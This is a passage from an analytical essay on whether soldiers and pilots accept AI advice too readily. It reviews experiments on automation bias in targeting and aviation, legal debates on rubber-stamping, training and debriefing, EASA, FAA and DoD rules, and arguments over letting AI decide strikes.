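Greater caution about high collateral damage can be reasonable. Under the threshold rule given earlier, the confidence an operator needs before accepting advice rises with the harm that wrong advice would do. A soldier might expect the human officers to be right 85% of the time and the machine 75%. At a threshold of 67%, the soldier approves strikes recommended by either. If more civilians are at risk and the threshold rises to 80%, the soldier approves only the human officers' strikes. The results would look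 like algorithm aversion even though the soldier is following a sensible rule. Whether it is aversion depends on the machine's actual accuracy.

Another reason the study should have only a modest effect on debates about fast decisions is that the abstract and the essay mention no time limit. Neither does the project page, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, which describes an experimental survey with simulated decisions. Three pieces of source data might take ten or fifteen seconds to read. People who have that time can weigh the evidence, which may be why they stopped caring whether the advice came from a machine. With five seconds, they might go back to judging the advice by its source.

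### Labels that made no difference

In an Australian experiment, the decisions had right answers and participants had to make them as events unfolded. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers to play the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger appeared carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone, and the trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out. The orders allowed trainees to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent.

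Some clips had boxes and labels on the screen, imitating software that recognises objects. The labels could be right or wrong. There was no statistically significant difference in how often trainees decided correctly with right labels, wrong labels or no labels.

In the clips with a phone or a gun, labels may not have helped because trainees already did so well. The published estimates imply that they were right about 95% of the time in those clips when the picture was sharp. This explanation doesn't fit the clips with a camera or a rifle. There, the estimates imply that trainees were right about 93% of the time for the rifle but only 29% for the camera, so they shot the person with the camera about seven times in ten, and a correct label still did not measurably help. These percentages assume that the estimates come from a standard logit model, as their format suggests.

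Dobos and colleagues offer two explanations, and both seem plausible. They had told participants that the labels might be wrong, which may have led some to ignore them altogether. People also tend to prefer what they see for themselves, particularly when a life is at stake. A label gives the viewer nothing to check except the same picture. It doesn't show which part of the image the software classified as a rifle, or how often the software confuses rifles with cameras.

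With 81 participants, the study could also have missed a real effect. Going by the margins of error, a correct label could have raised or lowered the 29% by eight or nine percentage points without the researchers detecting it. Eight fewer people shot per hundred would matter a great deal, so the result is best read as ruling out only a large effect of labels on trainees who had been warned about them. Dobos and colleagues want further tests in more complex and stressful simulations, where the right decision is less obvious.

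### When the machine is usually right

Operators learn how reliable a machine is by working with it for months, but cadets could not learn this in a 12-minute survey. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of that knowledge. The 193 participants, mostly students, each completed 120 missions. In each mission, they had 60 seconds to accept the machine's choice of uncrewed vehicle or take the alternative, and afterward they learned whether they had been right.

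The machine gave accurate information on 65% of missions for half of the participants and on 90% for the others. Everyone saw how the machine scored the two vehicles. The more transparent display also showed the machine's calculations, as in the vehicle-selection experiment described earlier.

Participants also had to say whether the machine's information was accurate, and accepting right advice counted as a success only if they got that right too. The two-by-two table lacks this check, so it gives full credit to an operator who accepts good advice for a bad reason. A pilot who accepts "Divert to Shannon" without noticing that the wind report is an hour old may be right only by luck.

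People working with the 65% machine rejected more of its good advice than people working with the 90% machine did, but the more transparent display removed this difference. Those with the 90% machine accepted more of its bad advice, even with the more transparent display. Gegoff and colleagues think that people check a machine less once it has proved reliable. This is sensible, but people who have stopped looking at the graph will not notice a missing rain symbol.

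A more accurate machine can lead to fewer bad decisions even if its operators accept a larger share of its errors. Suppose one machine is wrong in 35 of 100 cases and its operators accept 40% of the errors, while another is wrong in 10 of 100 and its operators accept 60%. The first machine leads to 14 bad decisions and the second to six. However, those six are the ones an explanation is least likely to prevent, so checks that do not depend on the operator's attention, such as automatic constraint checks, become more valuable as the machine improves.

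Another approach is to tell operators when they trust the machine too much or too little. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this with a similar task. When a participant's trust did not match the machine's performance, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. The messages did not help people use the advice more accurately or add to the benefit of a more transparent display. Transparency by itself improved accuracy and speed and lowered perceived workload.

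The message probably failed because it was about the person's general habits. Someone who learns that they agree too often still has to work out which recommendation to reject. The confidence labels in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had a similar weakness, since they were a cue for students to be more doubtful but didn't show where the mistake was. A message such as "Wind report is 55 minutes old" gives the operator something to check. "Take your time" is also poor advice for a crew under time pressure.

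### What the studies can be compared on

| | Participants | Are there right answers? | Did the explanation vary? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Yes | No, only a cue about testing | 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | None reported | Yes, details of sources | None reported |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Yes | No, only object labels | Clips of about 20 seconds |
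| Gegoff and colleagues | 193 students and local residents | Yes | Yes, the machine's calculations | 60 seconds |

These experiments provide no evidence that explanations help soldiers reject bad advice. Only Gegoff and colleagues both varied the explanation and had correct answers to score decisions against, but their participants were not soldiers. Of the three military studies, one varied the explanation but cannot show whether decisions improved, and the other two can score decisions but did not test an explanation.

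### The dispute over rubber-stamping

Many lawyers who write about targeting expect people to approve whatever the machine proposes. Woodcock and Dorsey, writing for Opinio Juris, argue that operators increasingly approve outputs instead of questioning the intelligence behind them. They attribute this to machines that shorten the time for each decision, increase the number of decisions, and present results through smooth interfaces that hide where the data came from. They think the friction in a slow process is useful because it gives people a chance to verify and doubt.

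They cite reports that American forces struck about 5,000 targets in 96 hours early in the 2026 war against Iran, and that the Pentagon hopes to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. The first figure averages one target every 69 seconds, and the second would be one every 3.6 seconds. At the faster rate, a hundred reviewers could spend six minutes on each target if they all worked the whole shift without a break.

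Another legal objection is that some targeting decisions have no correct answer to score operators against. The law forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, and people must weigh the two. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) argues that overreliance on computer models may displace this kind of judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) similarly warns against replacing it with statistical inference. Aircraft identification tasks cannot test this concern, because each aircraft is either friendly or hostile. In decisions that do require weighing harm against advantage, researchers could still plant clear factual errors, such as leaving a school off the map, and count how many people notice.

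Shereshevsky, a scholar of the law of war, thinks his colleagues have repeated the rubber-stamp assumption until it is close to conventional wisdom. He says they often lack evidence for it and ignore research showing that people are reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He also calls *Black Box Warfare* a single study with clear limitations. His criticism has some merit, since none of the three military studies found soldiers who simply followed the machine.

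The legal papers do not discuss these experiments, but their argument contains a reply. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, attribute the danger to a combination of cognitive bias, system error and speed within a military organisation. Woodcock and Dorsey add habit and institutional routine. A survey measures how one rested person responds to a few cases. It does not include the 300th target of a night shift, a commander waiting for a list, or colleagues who approve theirs faster. Cadets also have not spent years approving recommendations. A soldier who rejects doubtful machine advice in a survey might well approve it under those conditions.

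This reply is plausible, but the evidence from real operations is also poor. The best-known example is the Israeli system Lavender. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* relays claims that people checked targets for less than a minute. Fortune (2024) notes that the sources were anonymous and that it could not verify them. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Kahn and colleagues believe the early reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong.

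Even a reliable record of 20-second checks would not show what caused them. RUSI thinks the likely causes are a mix of automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets and tired analysts. Georgia Tech (2026) argues that permissive Israeli rules of engagement probably matter more than automation bias for civilian deaths in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues similarly attribute how the military used Lavender to the level of confidence commanders were prepared to accept. If a commander accepts targets at 70% confidence, an operator who approves them is following policy, and a better explanation on the screen will change little.

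The remedy depends on why operators accept bad advice. Checkable reasons may help an operator who trusts the machine too much, but they will not help one who has no time to read them. That operator needs fewer targets or more colleagues. Shereshevsky raises a further problem that no explanation can solve. A human staff might find 100 lawful targets in a year, while a machine could propose 50 a day. If one approval in 100 is a mistake, there would be about 180 mistakes a year instead of one. Even without mistakes, armed forces could destroy far more than before while staying within the law. Shereshevsky considers this the more serious risk, although his argument is theoretical. One of his proposals is that machine-assisted strikes that endanger civilians be allowed only against high-value targets.

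An experiment could separate the effects of automation bias and pressure. Experienced targeting staff would review the same list of targets, including planted errors, during a full shift. Half would be told that the list came from a machine and half that it came from human analysts. Within each group, some would review ten targets an hour and others 60. If reviewers missed more errors only when they thought the list came from a machine, the lawyers would be right about automation bias. If they missed more at the faster pace regardless of the supposed source, the main problem would be the volume of work. Adding a commander who asks every half hour how many targets are ready would test the effect of pressure from above.

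## Training, debriefing and approval for use

Much of what an operator needs to know about a machine stays the same from one recommendation to the next, so operators can learn it in training. A pilot who knows that the diversion software uses hourly wind reports needs to see only the time of the latest report on the screen. The crew can go through the rest of the explanation after landing, when there is no deadline.

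### Before the first recommendation

*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) argues that pilots cannot follow an AI's reasoning, however much theoretical training they have, unless the system explains it. That is probably true of the calculations inside a large neural network. But pilots can catch many errors if they know simpler facts, such as that the software is not updated when a runway closes after take-off. One page of such facts could cover most of the failures the developers already know about.

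Pilots also need practice at spotting wrong recommendations, and normal flying provides very little. Suppose a pilot gets two diversion recommendations a year and 1% of them are wrong. On average, the pilot will see a wrong one every 50 years, so nearly all the practice has to come from errors planted in simulator sessions.

Some laboratory evidence supports letting trainees see an aid fail. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 2008), 24 people ran a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail during training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not completely remove the risk of following a wrong one.

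That experiment shows that the effects of training carried over to a later session on the same simulator. Evidence that they carry over to real decisions is much weaker. The West Point cadets followed less bad advice than civilians did, but the two groups differed in too many ways to attribute this to training. Nobody appears to have tracked operators from error training into real flights or operations and measured how much bad advice they accepted.

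Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, propose a different exercise, in which the AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clear right answer. Crews would say aloud what they had expected and how the advice differed, and instructors would assess how they handled the confusion. This would complement exercises with planted errors, since a crew that has only looked for faults may learn to reject anything odd. The proposal is conceptual and has not been trialled. Regulators also have no common list of the skills a pilot needs for working with AI.

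For military staffs, CSET recommends examinations and formal qualifications for operators involved in lethal operations, and regular recertification of their units. Commanders would also set the time, place and circumstances in which a unit may use the software. An examination could include the test with planted errors described earlier, so that a unit must catch bad advice to qualify.

Crews can also agree in advance how to treat each kind of advice. For an airliner, the agreement might look like this:

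| Advice | What the crew does | Why |
|---|---|---|
| TCAS commands a climb | Obeys at once | There are only seconds to act, and the system has a long record on a narrow task |
| Divert to the alternate in the flight plan | Checks one figure, then accepts | Planners assessed the airport before take-off |
| Divert anywhere else | Compares it with the airport the crew would have chosen | The advice departs from the plan |
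| Any diversion marked "outside tested conditions" | Uses it only if another source supports it | The software's record does not cover the case |

The agreement has to be the same in every manual, but it differed for the two crews at Überlingen. It also goes out of date. If developers update the software every month and crews train every six months, a crew's training will be about three versions old on average. An update that changes how the software fails therefore needs its own briefing, even if the screen looks the same.

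### Replaying the decision

A debriefing can explain far more than a live display if the system kept a record. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) says in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning that the record should let investigators reconstruct the order of the system's inputs and outputs and find where cooperation between the system and the user broke down. That may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. EASA also wants airlines to use such data to monitor how crews use the system, and makers to use it to detect when conditions in service drift from those they designed for.

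Suppose a crew accepted the advice to divert to Shannon and landed safely. An instructor could stop the replay when the recommendation appeared, show only what the crew could see then, and ask them to decide again. Then the instructor would open the log, where the crew might see that the wind report was 55 minutes old. The order matters because people who start from a good outcome tend to conclude that the decision was good too.

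The log should also help in assessing the option the crew did not take. A crew that diverts never learns firsthand whether it could have landed at Dublin, but later wind reports can often show whether it could have. This assessment is harder for military staffs because, if a commander rejects a strike, there may never be any evidence of what was in the building.

Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that debriefings improved performance by about 25% on average. Their analysis predates today's AI advisers, so it does not show whether a replay helps people spot the next wrong recommendation.

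Crews will speak openly only if they do not expect punishment. The US Aviation Safety Reporting System gives pilots who report their own mistakes immunity from prosecution, with a few exceptions. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* notes that this immunity may need to be reconsidered if AI systems start reporting deviations automatically. Pilots who think that every rejected recommendation will count against them may accept a doubtful one to avoid the paperwork.

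### Trust that comes with use

Officials often describe the purpose of training as building trust, although people can become comfortable with a bad system too. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall says that simulations and exercises will be key to trust between operators and semi-autonomous drones. *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026) reports that making leaders and operators comfortable with AI agents will take new doctrine, training and permissions.

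Many operators at DASH-3, the Air Force planning trial described earlier, were sceptical at first, but Henley reports that their trust steadily increased. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen had doubted that software could handle such nuanced planning. She found the tools easy to use and said that some of their outputs were "about 80% solutions", which increased her trust. She treated the outputs as a starting point, which is sensible with an imperfect tool, but ease of use and time saved do not show that a tool's outputs are correct.

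The simulation also did not fully include weather, so staff introduced effects such as airfield closures by hand. Cloud had already caused difficulty for one of the DASH-2 tools. Operators may have been right to trust the DASH-3 tools on the problems they saw, but they had little chance to learn how cloud affected the tools.

Henley writes for the Air Force wing that includes the host unit and gives quotations rather than measurements of trust. The organisers could still test whether the trust was deserved by comparing how much operators trusted each of the seven teams' tools. If operators came to trust the weaker tools as much as the best one, their trust probably came mostly from familiarity.

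A pilot in an earlier trial had the opposite reaction. The trial was part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which AI assisted pilots in simulated and real aircraft. Seck (2023), in *Teaming Up With AI*, reports that the pilot kept switching off the assistant before it could help, convinced that it would make mistakes and endanger the mission. He may have been right, but his distrust, like blind trust, was not based on the assistant's performance, because he never let it act. Switching it off also kept him from learning anything that might change his mind.

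DARPA later fitted pilots in training jets with heart-rate and sweat sensors to find out whether they trusted the AI. The sensors can show that a pilot is calm, but not whether that calm is justified.

Leaders are open to the same effect. In May 2024 Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in an F-16 flown by AI. The Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) describes the flight as a public statement of confidence. A passage quoted in Slashdot's *AI-operated F-16 jet carries Air Force official into 550-mph aerial combat test* says he had seen enough in an hour to trust this AI to decide whether to launch weapons. An hour is very little evidence, because even an AI that made a dangerous error every two hours on average would complete a one-hour flight without one about 60% of the time.

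The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system is a better model of how trust should develop. It takes over the controls and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground. After its introduction in 2014, its false alarms and unnecessary pull-ups annoyed pilots, and some disabled it. Engineers improved it, and commanders then made pilots use it. Seck reports that by late 2023 it had saved 11 pilots who had passed out or become disoriented. Compulsory use let pilots see how well the improved system worked, but it would not have reduced the early version's false alarms.

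### What approval bodies ask for

EASA sorts aviation AI into three levels. Level 1 systems assist people, Level 2 systems decide or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems can operate with little or no human involvement during operation. A diversion assistant that only makes recommendations would be at Level 1.

Under the concept paper's objectives for end users, an explanation should be clear and let the user judge whether the output is appropriate. The maker has to define when the explanation will appear, taking account of the urgency of the situation and the user's needs. The detail should suit the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the user should be able to ask for more. The two-second line about Dublin's crosswind, with the rest one press away, would fit this guidance. But a maker could also defend the 12-second version, because the objectives do not specify how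 quickly users must understand an explanation or how many errors they must catch.

EASA also wants the software to indicate its confidence and to check that its inputs stay within its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the maker has shown that it works. A warning such as "Outside tested conditions: ice on runway" takes less than two seconds to read and would let a crew use the software's test record without memorising its limits. EASA (2026) has since released a draft of the next issue, which adds Level 3 and covers operations where the user is remote or absent.

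The 2025 rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, is the first step towards turning this guidance into regulation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, it leaves generative AI for later, so it does not yet cover language-model cockpit assistants. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect the general requirements to the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include the licensing rules for aircrew and controllers among those affected, so training with AI could eventually become part of a licence.

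EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It also suggested that AI tools used by approved organisations may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This exemption makes sense for a maintenance planner who has an afternoon to check a schedule, but it would be dangerous if makers could count a pilot's two-second glance as verification. EASA seems aware of the problem, since it warns in the same paper that just placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

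The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) focuses more on showing that AI is safe than on what information AI should give pilots. It distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in service. Crews would need new briefings more often for AI that keeps learning.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons such as Patriot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators and give them transparent feedback on the system's status. Mistakes in planning software that only recommends targets to a staff can kill just as many people, but such software generally falls outside the directive.

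| Document | Status | Measurable threshold for explanations |
|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance, March 2024 | None; the maker defines timing and detail |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft, June 2026; comments closed on 12 August | None in EASA's announcement |
| EASA NPA 2025-07 | Proposed rule, November 2025; still a proposal in September 2026 | None in EASA's summaries |
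| FAA roadmap | Plan, 2024; not a rule | None |
| Directive 3000.09 | Department policy, reissued January 2023 | None; "appropriate" has no number |

For large airliners, aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy the aircraft to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A single number for explanations would be harder to set, because TCAS and a diversion planner give crews different amounts of time. But a regulator could require each maker to declare and justify a pass mark before the trial, such as "crews understand the explanation within three seconds and reject 75% of planted errors". Otherwise a maker can run the trial first and then call the result adequate.

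### Must a commander understand the advice?

These documents assume that someone will understand at least part of what the machine does. Military writers disagree about whether a commander has to understand a recommendation before acting on it.

People who want machines to explain their recommendations argue that a commander cannot judge a plan without knowing its assumptions. CSET adds that no software can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do, so human judgement is still necessary. On this view, a commander who cannot find out why the machine prefers a plan should not approve it.

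In *Alien Oracles*, Hill and Blair (2025) think that trusting only the recommendations people can understand would throw away the most valuable advice. They expect AI's best plans to be the hardest to follow, like the move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake. An explanation that the system gives afterwards may be comforting but untrue. They also cite a simulated Taiwan crisis in which leaders slowed down to question the AI's logic. They would base trust on results instead, as doctors did with general anaesthetics, which they used for well over a century without fully knowing how they work.

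One proposed method borrows from artillery, where crews fire only when independently calculated solutions match. Several separately developed AIs would work on the same problem. If they agreed, the plan would go to the commander, and if they disagreed, people would investigate.

The method depends heavily on the AIs being independent. Suppose three of them choose between two plans and each is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three agree in 52% of cases, and the shared answer is right about 98% of the time. Now suppose a shared blind spot makes all three wrong in 10% of cases, though each is still right 80% of the time overall. They agree more often, in 73% of cases, but the shared answer is right only 86% of the time. Staff who saw the rate of agreement rise might therefore trust the system more, even though its shared answers had become less reliable.

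Requiring agreement may also filter out the unusual plans that Hill and Blair want to save. If one AI produces a brilliant plan and the other two produce a conventional one, the brilliant one goes to people who, according to Hill and Blair, cannot understand it. Having the other AIs test the plan in simulation, instead of producing their own, would reduce this problem, but only if the simulation resembles the war.

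Kendall would go further in some cases. In *‘Let the AI do it’* (Stassis, 2026), he says that once AI is better than a person at "deciding who to kill", the AI should do it. Somebody first has to show that the AI is better. The F-16's ground collision system meets a similar condition for pulling up, since an unconscious pilot cannot do it at all. Nobody has published a comparable record for choosing whom to attack.

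A test record is least reliable as evidence in new situations. If a system makes no errors in 300 trials, its true error rate is probably below 1%, but only in situations like those in the trials. Patriot's automatic mode, which suited heavy missile attacks, was dangerous when many friendly aircraft were flying. Monitoring can warn that an input is outside the tested range, but only for conditions that the designers thought to monitor. A reason such as "Dublin crosswind 41" gives the operator another chance to notice that something does not fit. Letting the machine decide alone removes that chance, which is a large loss unless the operator would have understood the situation no better than the machine.

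A classifier's past record also becomes misleading when the enemy adapts. An opponent who learns that the classifier looks for a long box can put long boxes on fuel trucks. If accuracy then fell from 90% to 60%, a staff checking ten results would have about a 60% chance of seeing four or more errors. At the old accuracy, that chance would be only about 1%, so four errors would be a strong warning. But the staff would need ten confirmed results, and confirmation after a strike can take days. An officer who has heard about the decoys and can see that the classifier based its label on the box can object at once. Directive 3000.09 requires testing against adaptive adversaries, though testers can only try the tricks they think of.

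The need for speed supports Kendall's view. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports experts' warnings about fast and reckless enemy AI agents that may not operate with the same oversight. A commander who insists on reading the machine's reasons could lose to such an opponent, at least in missile defence or electronic warfare. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports the opposite worry from critics at a Washington hearing two days later. An enemy can also exploit an automatic system by showing it whatever makes it fire. The case for letting the machine act is therefore strongest where waiting means certain loss and a mistaken shot would do little harm, and much weaker when the targets are buildings that will still be there tomorrow.

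Legal responsibility is a problem for all three views. The law of war requires people who plan attacks to do everything feasible to verify their targets. If a machine gives reasons for its recommendation, the commander has something to verify and a court has a record to examine. But a fluent explanation that misrepresents how the machine reached its recommendation could also give an excuse to a commander who checked nothing.

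A test record can help show that a commander acted reasonably, much as a doctor may prescribe an approved drug without knowing how it works. But just as the doctor still has to ask about allergies, the commander still has to check whether the target falls within the conditions of the tests and whether the data are current. These checks require a few facts about the inputs but no knowledge of the model's workings. A test record also cannot settle whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive.

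If the machine decides alone, responsibility has to rest with people who acted earlier. Directive 3000.09 puts a duty of care on those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon, and Ziakkas and colleagues hold that operators and their organisations remain responsible for AI recommendations. But it is hard to hold a crew responsible for a particular shot if they had no time to intervene. An armed force that wants to take Kendall's advice would need to name who is responsible for the choice of mode, the area, the hours of use and the evidence that the system was good enough before deploying it.
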